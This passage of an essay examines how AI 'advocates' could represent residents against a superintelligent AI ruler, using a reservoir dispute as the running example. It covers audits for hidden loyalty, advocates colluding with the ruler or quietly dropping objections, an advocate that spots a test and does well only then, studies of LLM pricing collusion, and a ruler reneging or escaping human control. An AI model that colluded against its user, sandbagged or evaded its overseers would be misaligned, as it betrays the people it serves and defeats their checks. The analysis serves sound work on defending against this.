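The duty would still be worth having without an independent court. Honest engineers could train advocates to meet it, and residents could cite it when an advocate fell short. The ruler might also enforce it against other people. If a construction company bribed a provider to weaken the farmer's objection, the ruler would have good reason to punish both, so the duty could protect her against everyone except the ruler.

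### Remedies when the ruler controls the chips

Greenblatt's preferred remedy is mandatory interoperability, which would require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models. Outsiders would need to be able to adjust all of a model's parameters, not just write instructions for it. Inspectors could check that companies provided this access honestly. A more robust option would be for companies to give their models to several secure third parties, which would run the retraining service. Other firms would then compete to sell the version most loyal to its user.

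He compares this to Chromium, the shared software that many web browsers are built on. The AI companies could still make about as much money, but they couldn't use their terms of service to control what people built. Some safeguard would still have to stop anyone from using the models to make bioweapons.

Greenblatt prefers this to open models because he thinks that open models will struggle to keep up with the best closed ones and that forcing companies to release their most capable models would be dangerous. One commenter doubts that retraining would help, since models are already trained to be helpful and can read a user's personal data without being retrained. They add that companies would still keep better models for themselves. A co-author of *The Intelligence Curse* expects that making an AI loyal to one person will take retraining, not just instructions.

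Retraining might also remove a hidden loyalty, but the people doing it wouldn't know whether they had succeeded. Under a superintelligent ruler, the scheme would depend on third parties that the ruler couldn't search, bribe or shut down. If the ruler controlled all the computers that could run a large model, no such third parties would exist.

Open models would last somewhat longer. Once thousands of people have copies, the ruler can't quietly update them all, and an old model won't pick up loyalties it wasn't built with. But it would fall further behind newer models every year, and it would still need chips to run.

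Local hardware gives the best protection against a ruler that controls the networks. If the farmer's advocate ran on a disconnected computer in her kitchen, the ruler couldn't remotely read their conversations, insert instructions or replace the model. The advocate would be fairly weak, though, and she couldn't replace the computer if the ruler stopped selling chips. She would also have to use the ruler's network to get the rainfall records and file her objection.

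She could use both kinds. A powerful hosted advocate would write the objection, and the small model at home would compare it with what she originally said. The small model couldn't assess the hydrology, but it could detect that the page about the graves was missing. In experiments by Wachowiak and colleagues, even weak wardens gave people considerable protection against manipulation.

Independent audits could catch obvious disloyalty but might miss an advocate that rarely betrays its user. If an advocate does so in one of every 10,000 disputes, an auditor who runs 1,000 random tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 30,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. If the advocate betrays only people who oppose this reservoir, random tests might never reveal it. The auditor could instead give the advocate the same case twice, with the same facts and client, presenting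 the reservoir once as the ruler's project and once as a private company's. If the advocate attacked the company's plan much harder, the farmer should find another advocate.

Whoever hosts the advocate could still show the auditor one model and give the farmer another. To rule that out, the auditor would need to inspect the computers that run the farmer's advocate, and the ruler would have to allow the inspection.

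None of these remedies works against a ruler that controls every chip and network and wants to capture the advocates. They could work if the ruler's control were incomplete, or if it decided to leave some computers alone because it wanted honest objections. In the second case, the residents would have to make sure it couldn't reverse that decision when an objection became inconvenient.

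## Whether advocates would collude with the ruler

Even if the residents make sure that nobody else can retrain their advocates, read their notes or switch them off, the farmer's advocate could still choose to let her down. It might discover the old mine under the proposed dam and say nothing, because the ruler offers it something for its silence or because its goals are similar to the ruler's. This would be collusion, an agreement or unspoken understanding between the advocate and the ruler at the farmer's expense. Protecting the advocate from interference does little to prevent collusion, because even an advocate running on a computer in her kitchen has to contact the ruler to file her objection, and it could make a deal then.

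In an explicit deal, the advocate and the ruler exchange promises. The ruler might offer the advocate more computing power if it drops a client's objection to a mine. An AI may have no use for money, but if its developers trained it to win cases, it might accept easy victories in other disputes in return.

The advocate and the ruler could collude tacitly, without promising each other anything. Over several years, the advocate might learn that the ruler pays quickly for small losses, such as broken fences, but fights every objection to a large project, such as a dam. The ruler might learn that an advocate with plenty of small claims to win rarely objects to large projects. An advocate that files 90 small complaints a year and wins 85 has a success rate of 94%. If it also filed ten difficult objections and won two, its rate would fall to 87%. An advocate that cared about its success rate would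 leave out the difficult objections, including the two it could have won.

The advocate might also honestly find nothing wrong with the plan, because it learned from the same material as the ruler and has the same blind spots. This isn't collusion, because nobody is hiding anything, but the farmer is no better off. A bigger reward for exposing flaws wouldn't help her, since the advocate hasn't noticed any.

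### The price of silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, journal version 1986) gave economists a simple way to analyse explicit deals. In its model, an employer hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the job is easier than the worker claims, and can hide this proof but can't forge it. The worker earns more if the proof stays hidden, and can offer the supervisor a share of the extra earnings to hide it. To prevent this, the employer has to pay the supervisor more for revealing the proof than the worker would pay to hide it.

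In the valley, the farmer corresponds to Tirole's employer, her advocate to the supervisor and the ruler to the worker. The comparison is imperfect because Tirole's employer also sets the worker's pay, a power the farmer doesn't have over the ruler, but the reasoning about bribes still applies.

Suppose that hiding a flaw is worth 100 to the ruler and that the advocate gains 10 by exposing it. The ruler can offer the advocate 11 for silence and still come out 89 ahead. To rule out a bribe, the farmer would have to raise the advocate's reward to at least 100, the most the ruler would pay. She probably can't afford that, because the house she is protecting is worth far less than the water supply for several cities that the ruler is protecting.

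She could instead rely on having many advocates. Suppose eleven independent advocates have found the flaw, each gains 10 by exposing it, and any one of them can make it public. To keep it secret, the ruler has to pay each of them at least 10. That comes to at least 110 for a secret worth 100, so the ruler would lose by bribing them.

This protection is weaker than it looks, because the ruler has to pay only the advocates that have found the flaw. If three of the eleven have found it, bribing them costs about 30. Three advocates would be too expensive to bribe only if the reward were more than 33 each.

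The ruler could also pay advocates not to search. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of bribe to Tirole's model. Suppose a search costs each advocate 1 and has a 20% chance of finding the flaw. If the others stay quiet, searching is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to an advocate, so it would accept slightly more than 1 not to search. The ruler could bribe all eleven for about 11, as long as it could check that they didn't search. Each advocate could then truthfully tell its principal that it had found no problems.

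Bac and Kucuksenel find that an employer can ignore this danger when supervision costs little and is likely to find something. The same is true in the invented example. If searching cost nothing and always worked, each advocate would want the full 10 for not searching, and the total would return to 110. Good access to the ruler's records would therefore make advocates both better informed and harder to bribe.

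Having eleven advocates helps least when they all run on one model. A single change to that model may silence them all, for far less than 110. They could also all give in without any such change. Suppose each model has a 90% chance of accepting the ruler's offer. Eleven models that decided independently would all accept only about 31% of the time, so at least one would probably reveal the flaw, but eleven copies that always decided alike would all accept 90% of the time. The residents should therefore count different models rather than advocates.

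### Why AIs might cooperate easily

The cryptographer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggests that AIs may be able to cooperate more easily than people can. Two companies can cooperate by trading, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. They can also merge, which avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the larger company working towards its goals. Merging might work much better for AIs than for companies, because two AIs could replace themselves with a new one that pursued the goals of both.

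Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with people through the same law they used among themselves. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law among themselves, so efforts to preserve today's legal institutions for the AI era would probably fail.

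Dai also argues that an AI that people can shut down or alter seemingly couldn't merge with one that they can't, which could put the controllable AI at a competitive disadvantage. The farmer's power to dismiss her advocate would therefore give her some protection, since the ruler couldn't rely on a deal she might cancel. But it would also give others less reason to rely on her advocate's honest promises. Residents might come under pressure to give up control of their advocates to get better results.

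A merger between an advocate and the ruler could help or hurt the person the advocate represents. If the advocate wanted exactly what she wanted, merging could give her wishes a small but lasting weight in the ruler's own goals, which might matter more to her than any number of hearings. But if their goals differed, the ruler would take on the advocate's goals instead of hers, and she would have nobody left to object on her behalf.

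Today's AIs can't merge in this way. Even AIs that could verify every promise might disagree about how to divide the gains. But this may be only a small obstacle to collusion between an advocate and a superintelligent ruler, because the advocate has so little to bargain with that it would probably accept whatever share the ruler offered.

Brin's plan to reward AIs for exposing one another works only if they don't cooperate too well. Sceptics of such plans often argue that if twenty superintelligent AIs would all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to trick them into betraying one another. The AIs might predict each other accurately enough to trust each other, while people, who couldn't predict any of them, would be left out of the arrangement.

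Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, accepts that some AIs will cheat, but he is impatient with people who assume they will all conspire. He suggests, in a remark that a reader quotes under the post, that these people are imagining what they would do themselves. The reader takes this as an admission that the danger is real, because at least one such person will deliberately build an AI that conspires.

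Another reader asked a chatbot to criticise Brin's article. The chatbot replied with the question of what would happen if some AIs were less inclined to monitor the others, or if their designers had made them resistant to monitoring. When the reader asked who would set the rules, it answered that whoever oversaw the AIs would need overseeing too.

Brin is right that conspiracy isn't inevitable, but the sceptics' argument doesn't require it to be. A single ruler only needs the farmer's advocate to keep quiet, rather than twenty rivals to join it.

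### Cooperation without communication

AI agents can already cooperate without exchanging messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit and could see past prices and its own sales, but nobody told it to avoid competition or that its rival was an AI. The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. With one version of the instructions, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have.

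Keeping prices high can make sense even for a selfish firm. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version of the same market with four firms. Each firm earns 0.20 a round if they all charge the monopoly price and 0.08 if they compete fully. A firm that undercuts the other three can earn 0.34 in that round, a gain of 0.14. If the others respond by competing fully, it then earns 0.08 a round instead of 0.20. It loses 0.12 in each round of this price war, so two rounds leave it worse off than if it had never undercut them.

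The agents seem to have reasoned roughly this way. They answered a rival's price cut with lower prices for several rounds, and some of their written plans mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset games to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more goods, the agents set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The main results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

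An advocate that deals with the ruler every week might reason similarly. It could win one case by exposing the mine, but the ruler might then contest every claim about a broken fence for a year. The ruler wouldn't have to threaten this, because the advocate could predict it. A provider might accidentally encourage this caution by telling its advocates to consider their long-term results.

However, the pricing agents were loyal to their firms. They earned the profit the firms wanted, at the expense of customers, whom they didn't represent. The experiment is good evidence that AIs can cooperate without communicating, but it doesn't show that they would betray the people they work for.

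Another example is closer to the farmer's situation because the people who lose are the ones with agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on markets where people use AI to shop. Platforms and sellers independently learn strategies that together exploit the shopping agents' biases, and consumers lose out. The farmer's advocate could likewise fail her without colluding with anyone, if the ruler and the company that sold the advocate separately learned to exploit its weaknesses.

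Some AIs may also favour AIs similar to themselves. Lee cites a 2025 study by Papachristou and Yuan in which language models forming networks preferred to link to models like themselves. If this preference extended to arguments, an advocate that resembled the ruler might trust the ruler's case more than it should. This is a guess, since choosing whom to connect with is quite different from judging a reservoir.

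### Designing against collusion

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks people can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems they don't trust. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a 2025 essay that restates his earlier work, he proposes splitting large tasks among many AIs. Some compete to propose and criticise plans, others compete to advise the people who choose one, and specialised agents carry it out in small steps while other AIs monitor them. A system that tried to deceive people would have to rely on every critic staying silent. Drexler argues that under the right conditions, collusion would be a losing strategy for even the most selfish superintelligence.

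He lists six conditions that make collusion harder. He mainly discusses question-answering AIs whose designers control what each one sees, so applying his argument to the valley and the ruler in this table extends it.

| Condition that hinders collusion | How the valley could meet it | How a single ruler could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Many parties would have to take part | Give all 4,000 residents an advocate | Run every advocate on one model |
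| One defector spoils the deal | Have a court investigate any flaw that an advocate reports | Ignore reports from a lone advocate |
| The parties differ in history and aims | Buy advocates from rival makers | License one maker, or train them all itself |
| The parties can communicate only in limited ways | Restrict private contact with the ruler | Make each advocate a secret offer |
| Each decision is a single move that others can barely observe | Use a fresh advocate for each dispute | Keep a file on which models accept deals |
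| The parties don't know one another's situation | Conceal which advocates have found a flaw | Watch which records each one opens |

Lee's experiment partly tests whether diversity helps. He filled a four-firm market with different combinations of cheap models from four companies and ran each combination 20 times. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from charging monopoly prices, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. When all four used GPT, they captured none of it, but only because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

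Mixing the models did not by itself reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the models they combined. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The residents might therefore gain little by buying from two makers instead of one. But Drexler also wants his AIs to have opposing objectives, whereas all of Lee's firms had the same objective, profit. An advocate that gained from exposing another's silence might behave differently.

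Telling advocates not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of AI agents, acting as firms, chose how much to produce. Forbidding collusion in the agents' instructions didn't reduce it, but an external enforcement mechanism did. In the valley, somebody other than the ruler would have to enforce the ban. The residents could do a little of this themselves by refusing to use any model they caught making a secret deal.

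Advocates' communication is harder to limit than that of Drexler's question-answering systems, because advocates have to talk to one another to pool their objections and to the ruler to negotiate. Keeping them apart could even help the ruler, which could then make each advocate an offer without the others knowing. It would be better to let advocates talk freely among themselves and to record everything that passes between them and the ruler.

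Having many advocates also protects only against flaws that many of them might notice. All 4,000 might study the dam, but probably only one will check the valuation of the farmer's house. If the ruler saves 30 by undervaluing the house and her advocate gains 10 by reporting it, a bribe of 11 is enough to keep the advocate silent. The residents could have a second advocate, from another household, check each valuation, and choose that advocate at random only after the first has reported. The ruler would then not know in advance which second advocate to bribe.

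Dai and Drexler could both be right, because Dai describes what AIs might do if they were free to make their own arrangements, and Drexler describes what designers could prevent. A ruler that also trained the advocates would decide which of these applied. If it disliked criticism, it could give the advocates goals that matched its own, so it would not need to bribe them.

If the ruler wanted criticism, Drexler's conditions would help it get some, and it would have every reason to follow them because a critic that never disagrees is useless. But to avoid passing its blind spots on to the advocates, the ruler should probably let people with different data and methods train them, even if that made the advocates less capable.

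### When a deal is honest

People would want an advocate that can make deals with the ruler. The offer to move the whole village together was a deal, and it left everyone in the valley better off than scattering them would have. A settlement is honest if the farmer knows what her advocate gave up and received, she could have refused it, and the advocate would have recommended the same terms even if it gained nothing from them.

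Suppose the ruler offers her $90,000 instead of $60,000 on condition that her advocate stops asking about the mine. If the advocate explains the danger and she accepts, it has served her faithfully. If it tells her only about the money, it has colluded with the ruler, but she can't tell this from the terms alone because the agreement and payment are the same in both cases.

Even an honest settlement may be bad for everyone else, because the mine might make the dam unsafe and the people downstream didn't agree to keep quiet about it. The residents could require advocates to publish evidence of any serious flaw, even when a case settles. The ruler could then compensate the farmer for her house but couldn't pay her to keep the flaw secret, so she would probably lose the extra $30,000 offered for her silence. The rule would also make it pointless to bribe her advocate after it found a flaw, though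 the ruler could still pay it not to look for one.

An advocate that represents many residents might also trade one client's interests for those of others. It might give up the farmer's graves in exchange for better compensation for 300 of her neighbours, even if it gained nothing for itself. She should be able to find out whether the ruler's offer depended on anyone else's case.

To check a settlement, she would need the full record of the negotiation and a list of everything her advocate received from the ruler, including computing power and favourable treatment in other cases. A second advocate, from a different maker, could read the record before she signed and earn a reward if it found something she hadn't been told. The ruler might bribe the second advocate too, so it would help if nobody knew beforehand which advocate would do the review.

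The residents could also test whether an advocate was holding back. Suppose it normally finds 80% of the errors that auditors insert into a private company's plans. The residents could insert 20 similar errors into one of the ruler's plans and expect it to report about 16. An honest advocate would report ten or fewer only about once in 400 tests. A low score could also mean the errors were unusually hard to find, and a clever advocate might recognise the test and do its best only then.

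If an advocate colluded tacitly with the ruler, or just happened to share its opinion, the record would show no suspicious offer. The best evidence might be the objections that advocates never file. If thousands of advocates win claims about fences year after year and none challenges a dam, the residents should ask an outsider to look at the dams, even if every settlement seems fair.

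## What would make the ruler answer

Suppose the farmer's advocate is honest and has negotiated a good deal. The ruler will pay each resident $60,000 and build a new village for all of them once they have left the valley. After they leave, the ruler has the land, and keeping its promise would cost $400 million. An honest ruler would pay anyway, but the residents need some way to make any other ruler pay.

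Krier admits that his own proposal has this problem. A resident can sue a company that cheats her, but no higher authority can enforce a sovereign's contracts, so "the sovereign can always renege". He takes this point from the economist Daron Acemoglu.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Coase's argument about factories and their neighbours has a political version. If bargaining costs nothing, people should agree on whichever policy produces the most in total and share the gain, no matter who holds power. A dictator who makes $1 million from a policy that costs his subjects $5 million should drop it if they offer him $2 million. But if they pay first, he can take the money and keep the policy, and if he first gives up the power to impose it, they no longer have a reason to pay.

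Acemoglu (2002) argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that commitment problems are inherent in politics, because no outside agency can force people in power to keep their agreements. A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports this, finding that players reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when some players had more ways than others.

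An honest ruler has the problem too. If the residents expect it to break its word, they will stay in the valley until it removes them, and a plan that was better for everyone will fail. The ruler might therefore want a court that could force it to pay, because people would then believe its promises.

The prospect of future deals could partly replace the court. Suppose people would refuse any more deals after one betrayal, and each deal would have earned the ruler $30 million. Breaking the promise to the valley saves the ruler $400 million, but leaves it worse off once it has lost 14 deals. This restrains the ruler only if it needs people's agreement, because a ruler that can take land without a deal has much less to lose.

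### Audits that the ruler runs

Besides public records, Krier would automate audits, the monitoring of public spending and the resolution of disputes. For example, the ruler might publish that it owes the farmer $60,000. One program would then check whether the money had arrived, and another would order payment if it hadn't. A ruler that controlled both programs could change the published debt, count the cost of moving the farmer's furniture as part of the payment, or ignore the order.

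The residents could guard against some of this by keeping their own copies of the record and having their advocates run separate audits. They would then know that the ruler hadn't paid, but they still couldn't make it pay.

Krier relies on the state's courts to enforce deals between private parties. That doesn't help with a debt the state itself owes, unless the court can give orders to the state.

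### Four powers an advocate could have

The weakest useful power is a right to a hearing, which would require the ruler to receive the farmer's objection before it starts building. A two-week filing period would delay the reservoir by only two weeks, since the ruler can read the objection in seconds. If the ruler cares about the residents and had overlooked that the reservoir would scatter the village, a hearing could be enough. But the ruler may also hear the objection and build the reservoir anyway.

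A right to reasons would oblige the ruler to answer each distinct objection and publish the calculation behind its decision. The advocate could then find the page that lists 4,000 separate relocations, though studying the answer might take another month. The ruler might also abandon a few good decisions because it couldn't explain them to anyone, just as the humans in Conitzer's example cannot explain a fungus to ants. The main weakness is that a superintelligence could write an excellent justification that had nothing to do with why it acted, and an advocate could check the sums in it without being able to tell whether the ruler had relied on them.

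An advocate with the power to suspend could stop construction for a fixed period while the ruler reconsidered. Suppose a six-month delay costs the cities $10 million in emergency water. In the earlier example, scattering the village did $50 million more harm than good, while moving it together produced a gain of $30 million, so switching plans is worth $80 million. A suspension then pays for itself if it has at least a one in eight chance of producing the switch. Suspension is most valuable when a decision is irreversible, such as flooding the graves.

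The power needs a limit, however, because all 4,000 residents could impose six-month suspensions one after another and delay the reservoir for 2,000 years. A better rule would allow only one suspension for each decision, and the residents' advocates would have to request it together. Even one suspension could ruin a good plan if the reservoir had to fill before the next drought.

The strongest power is to take the decision to an arbiter that the ruler cannot overrule, such as a court that can cancel the dam or order the ruler to move the village together. Unlike a suspension, the arbiter's decision doesn't expire, so a mistaken one stays in force. Suppose that 20 of every 100 challenges are sound and that the arbiter judges 80% of cases correctly. It will correct 16 bad decisions and block 16 good ones. If each correction is worth $80 million and each blocked good decision loses $30 million,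 the net gain is $800 million. But half of the arbiter's interventions will be mistakes, and the ruler can point to them all.

### What lawyers achieve in courts with power

Courts issue binding orders to landlords and government agencies, so experimental studies of legal aid offer some evidence of what representation achieves before a body with that power.

*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reports the first randomised trial of legal help in New York City's housing court. By one 1993 estimate, 98% of landlords there had lawyers, compared with 12% of tenants. Between September 1993 and June 1994, project staff approached poor tenants queuing at the Manhattan court to answer claims for unpaid rent. A legal aid lawyer checked each case, then opened an envelope to see whether the tenant would get help or go back to the queue. The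 trial compared 134 tenants in each group.

Tenants who went back to the queue lost 52% of their cases, and those in the other group lost 32%. Only 56% of that group got a lawyer. After adjusting for this, Seron and colleagues estimate that having a lawyer reduced the share of tenants who lost from 51% to 22%.

The volunteer lawyers mostly came from corporate firms and had little experience of housing law, but legal aid staff supervised them closely. According to those staff, the lawyers worked out how much rent the tenant really owed, negotiated more time to pay, pursued the welfare agency for missing money, and got the rent reduced when the landlord hadn't made repairs. An advocate in the valley would do much the same work. Cases with an offer of help took 111 days, while the others took 82. But after judgment, the parties filed further motions in 13% of the cases with an offer and 29%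 of those without.

These effects are large, but the project chose cases in which a lawyer seemed likely to help. Seron and colleagues also could not check whether landlords made the repairs the court ordered. Random assignment should have made the two groups' cases equally strong, but the results don't show whether the extra victories went to tenants who deserved to win, and the force of dissent depends on that.

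The benefit seems to have lasted when New York gave free lawyers to many more tenants. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* uses the programme's gradual expansion between 2016 and 2019. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose possession of their homes in court, were ordered to pay less, and faced fewer eviction warrants.

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, found no such benefit for people with disputed claims to unemployment pay. They studied 207 people who phoned the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students represent clients for free, and randomly chose 78 to receive an offer of representation. Of those 78, 76% won, compared with 72% of the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are consistent with the offer doing anything from lowering the win rate by six percentage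 points to raising it by 16. But the offer increased the average wait for a decision from 37 days to 53, so some people waited longer for money the state owed them.

The trial tested an offer of help from one provider, and around 39% of those who didn't get the offer seem to have found a representative elsewhere. Greiner and Pattanayak doubt that this hid a large effect. They think the people who phoned may have been unusually capable or may have had unusually strong cases. Even without an offer, callers appealing against a refusal won 65% of the time, compared with 47% across Massachusetts. The process also left less for a lawyer to do, because agency staff had already collected the documents and the judge questioned each witness before the two sides did. The issues may also have been fairly simple.

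A third trial, reported in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012), compared two amounts of legal help for people facing eviction in Massachusetts, most of whose cases went to a specialist housing court. Everyone received some instruction. People offered full representation then got about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time on average, while the others could get a lawyer's help only with negotiation and mediation on the day of a hearing, for an estimated 1.7 hours. The longer help made no significant difference to whether people kept their homes or how much money they owed. With 85 people in one group and 99 in the other, the trial could detect only large effects.

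Judges in that court made about one contested ruling for every four cases, because the parties settled nearly everything. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), by the same researchers, reports a very different result from an ordinary district court. About two-thirds of the people offered full representation there kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who got limited help.

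Older experiments suggest how a court can keep lawyers from helping their clients. Greiner and colleagues describe experiments by Stapleton and Teitelbaum, published in 1972, in two American juvenile courts with the pseudonyms Zenith and Gotham. In Zenith, the offer of a lawyer reduced findings of delinquency from 56% to 40%. In Gotham, it had no noticeable effect. Gotham's procedures were informal and gave the judge a central role, which allowed judges to discourage lawyers from insisting on their young clients' rights. A ruler that invited the farmer's advocate to a friendly conversation with no fixed rules could discourage the advocate from insisting on the farmer's rights in the same way.

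Lawyers therefore seem to help most when the opponent also has a lawyer and the rules let them do something useful. They seem to help least when the court already does their job or won't let them do it. In all these trials, though, the losing side had to obey the decision. A New York landlord couldn't lawfully evict a tenant just because he disagreed with the judge. The trials give good reason to put an advocate before a court that can bind the ruler, but they don't show that an advocate could achieve anything without such a court.

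### Ombudsmen and tribunes

An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies and can usually only recommend a remedy, but the bodies often comply. English councils follow nearly all of the Local Government Ombudsman's recommendations, though these are typically for remedies that are easy to provide, such as an apology, a new assessment or a modest payment.

Recommendations have less effect when following them is expensive. In March 2024, Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman recommended compensation for women whom the government had failed to inform properly about a rise in their pension age. The compensation could have cost up to £10.5 billion. That December, the government apologised for writing to the women too late but refused to pay them compensation.

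Courts can give the recommendations some force. In a 2008 case about lost pensions, the English Court of Appeal held that a minister needed good reasons to reject an ombudsman's findings and could not do so just because he preferred his own view. A right to reasons is more useful when a judge will examine them. The farmer's advocate could probably get the access road moved with an ombudsman's powers alone, but the reservoir dispute is more like the pensions case and might need a court.

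The tribunes of ancient Rome had much more power. According to tradition, the common people won the office in 494 BC by walking out of the city and refusing to serve in its army until the ruling families gave in. A tribune could veto the acts of magistrates and decrees of the Senate. The people backed this veto with their leverage as soldiers and an oath to kill anyone who harmed a tribune.

Rome later had ten tribunes at a time, and any one of them could veto another. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to take back public land from those who held more than the legal limit and distribute it to the poor. His colleague Marcus Octavius vetoed the bill. Plutarch, writing more than two centuries later, reports that rich landowners had pressed Octavius to veto it and that he held a lot of public land himself. Tiberius persuaded the assembly to vote Octavius out of office, and the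 bill passed. Later that year, a group of senators and their followers beat Tiberius to death.

A ruler could use the same weakness against the valley's advocates. If each of ten advocates has a 5% chance of giving in to the ruler, there is a 40% chance that at least one will, and with 4,000 advocates it is almost certain. An advocate should therefore be able to stop the ruler's decisions but not another advocate's challenge, so that the ruler gains little by winning over one advocate.

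The tribunes also show that an office can survive after it has stopped protecting anyone. In 23 BC the emperor Augustus received the powers of a tribune for life. Rome went on appointing tribunes, but they couldn't restrain him.

### Whether the ruler means well

The best argument against binding powers is that a good ruler would rarely need them. Suppose the ruler has already corrected most of its mistakes, so only two of every 100 challenges are sound. An arbiter that is right 80% of the time would then correct one or two bad decisions and block about 20 good ones. On the earlier figures, the corrections would gain roughly $130 million and the blocked decisions would lose roughly $590 million. The arbiter would break even only if about nine challenges in 100 were sound.

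The result in the Harvard trial fits this argument. If the ruler already looks for evidence on both sides, as the officials in Massachusetts did to some extent, an advocate may add more delay than benefit. A right to a hearing and to reasons would let a well-meaning ruler learn from the farmer without giving her the power to stop a reservoir that the cities badly need.

But nobody outside the ruler may know whether two or 20 in every 100 challenges are sound. If people accept the ruler's estimate, they are relying on the judgement they wanted the arbiter to check. Rare disasters are also easy to miss when looking only at the average. A dam that collapses because of an old mine could do far more harm than delays to 20 projects.

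A narrower arbiter might satisfy both sides by overturning a decision only when the advocate could demonstrate a clear error, such as a missing cost or a wrong sum. If it corrected one bad decision and blocked one good one in every 100 challenges, it would still produce a net gain of $50 million. But it would miss some of the ruler's worst mistakes, since those may be too subtle to demonstrate.

If the ruler is hostile, the arbiter's accuracy hardly matters. The ruler could replace the judges, cut off the court's electricity, or obey every ruling for ten years and then ignore a crucial one. A law declaring the arbiter supreme would not prevent this. The commenter's question about what an advocate could do for someone with nothing to bargain with also applies to a court that has nothing to withhold from the ruler.

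Somebody else could bind such a ruler only by controlling something it needed. For example, human engineers might hold the keys needed to close the dam's gates, or an independent AI might control part of the ruler's power supply. These would constrain the ruler, but a superintelligence might build another dam, find another source of power, or persuade the engineers to hand over the keys.

Formal powers therefore seem most useful against a ruler between these extremes. It might be mostly well-meaning but reluctant to admit mistakes, or depend on people and machines that obey the court. If the construction robots stop work when the court orders it, and the ruler can't quickly reprogram them, the farmer's advocate has a strong reason to go to court.

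### Keeping leverage before the ruler takes over

People have a much better chance of creating these powers, or the citizen-empowering state that Kulveit wants, before one AI controls everything.

But Acemoglu's problem applies here too. An AI that still needs people's cooperation might sincerely agree to obey an independent court, but once it no longer needs them, nobody can hold it to the agreement. A constitution that people write beforehand has the same weakness, because it will bind the AI only as far as someone can enforce it afterwards.

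People could hand over authority in stages. The AI might run water planning first, while people kept the courts, the police and the power stations. They could give it more only after it had obeyed some rulings it disliked. This would reveal a careless or impatient AI, but one that wanted full control would presumably obey until people had handed over the last of their authority.

It would be safer for people never to give the AI complete control. They would keep control of something it needed and couldn't easily replace, such as the power stations, and its authority to start new projects would lapse every few years unless an elected assembly renewed it. The AI would then be a powerful but limited government instead of an absolute ruler. People would lose some benefits, because power stations under human control might have more blackouts. A country that accepted these limits might also fall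 behind one that didn't.

Advocates could make such limits easier to keep. Each transfer of authority would probably look sensible by itself. If the AI offered to maintain the power stations and cut everyone's bills by a fifth, the farmer would have little reason to refuse. Her advocate could warn her that the court could control the AI only by switching off the power. The advocate could also find others who shared her concern and work with their advocates to challenge the transfer. The evidence from New York is most relevant at this stage, because the courts could still bind the government.

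If the transfer has already happened, her advocate can still ask for an independent court, but the ruler will decide whether she gets one.
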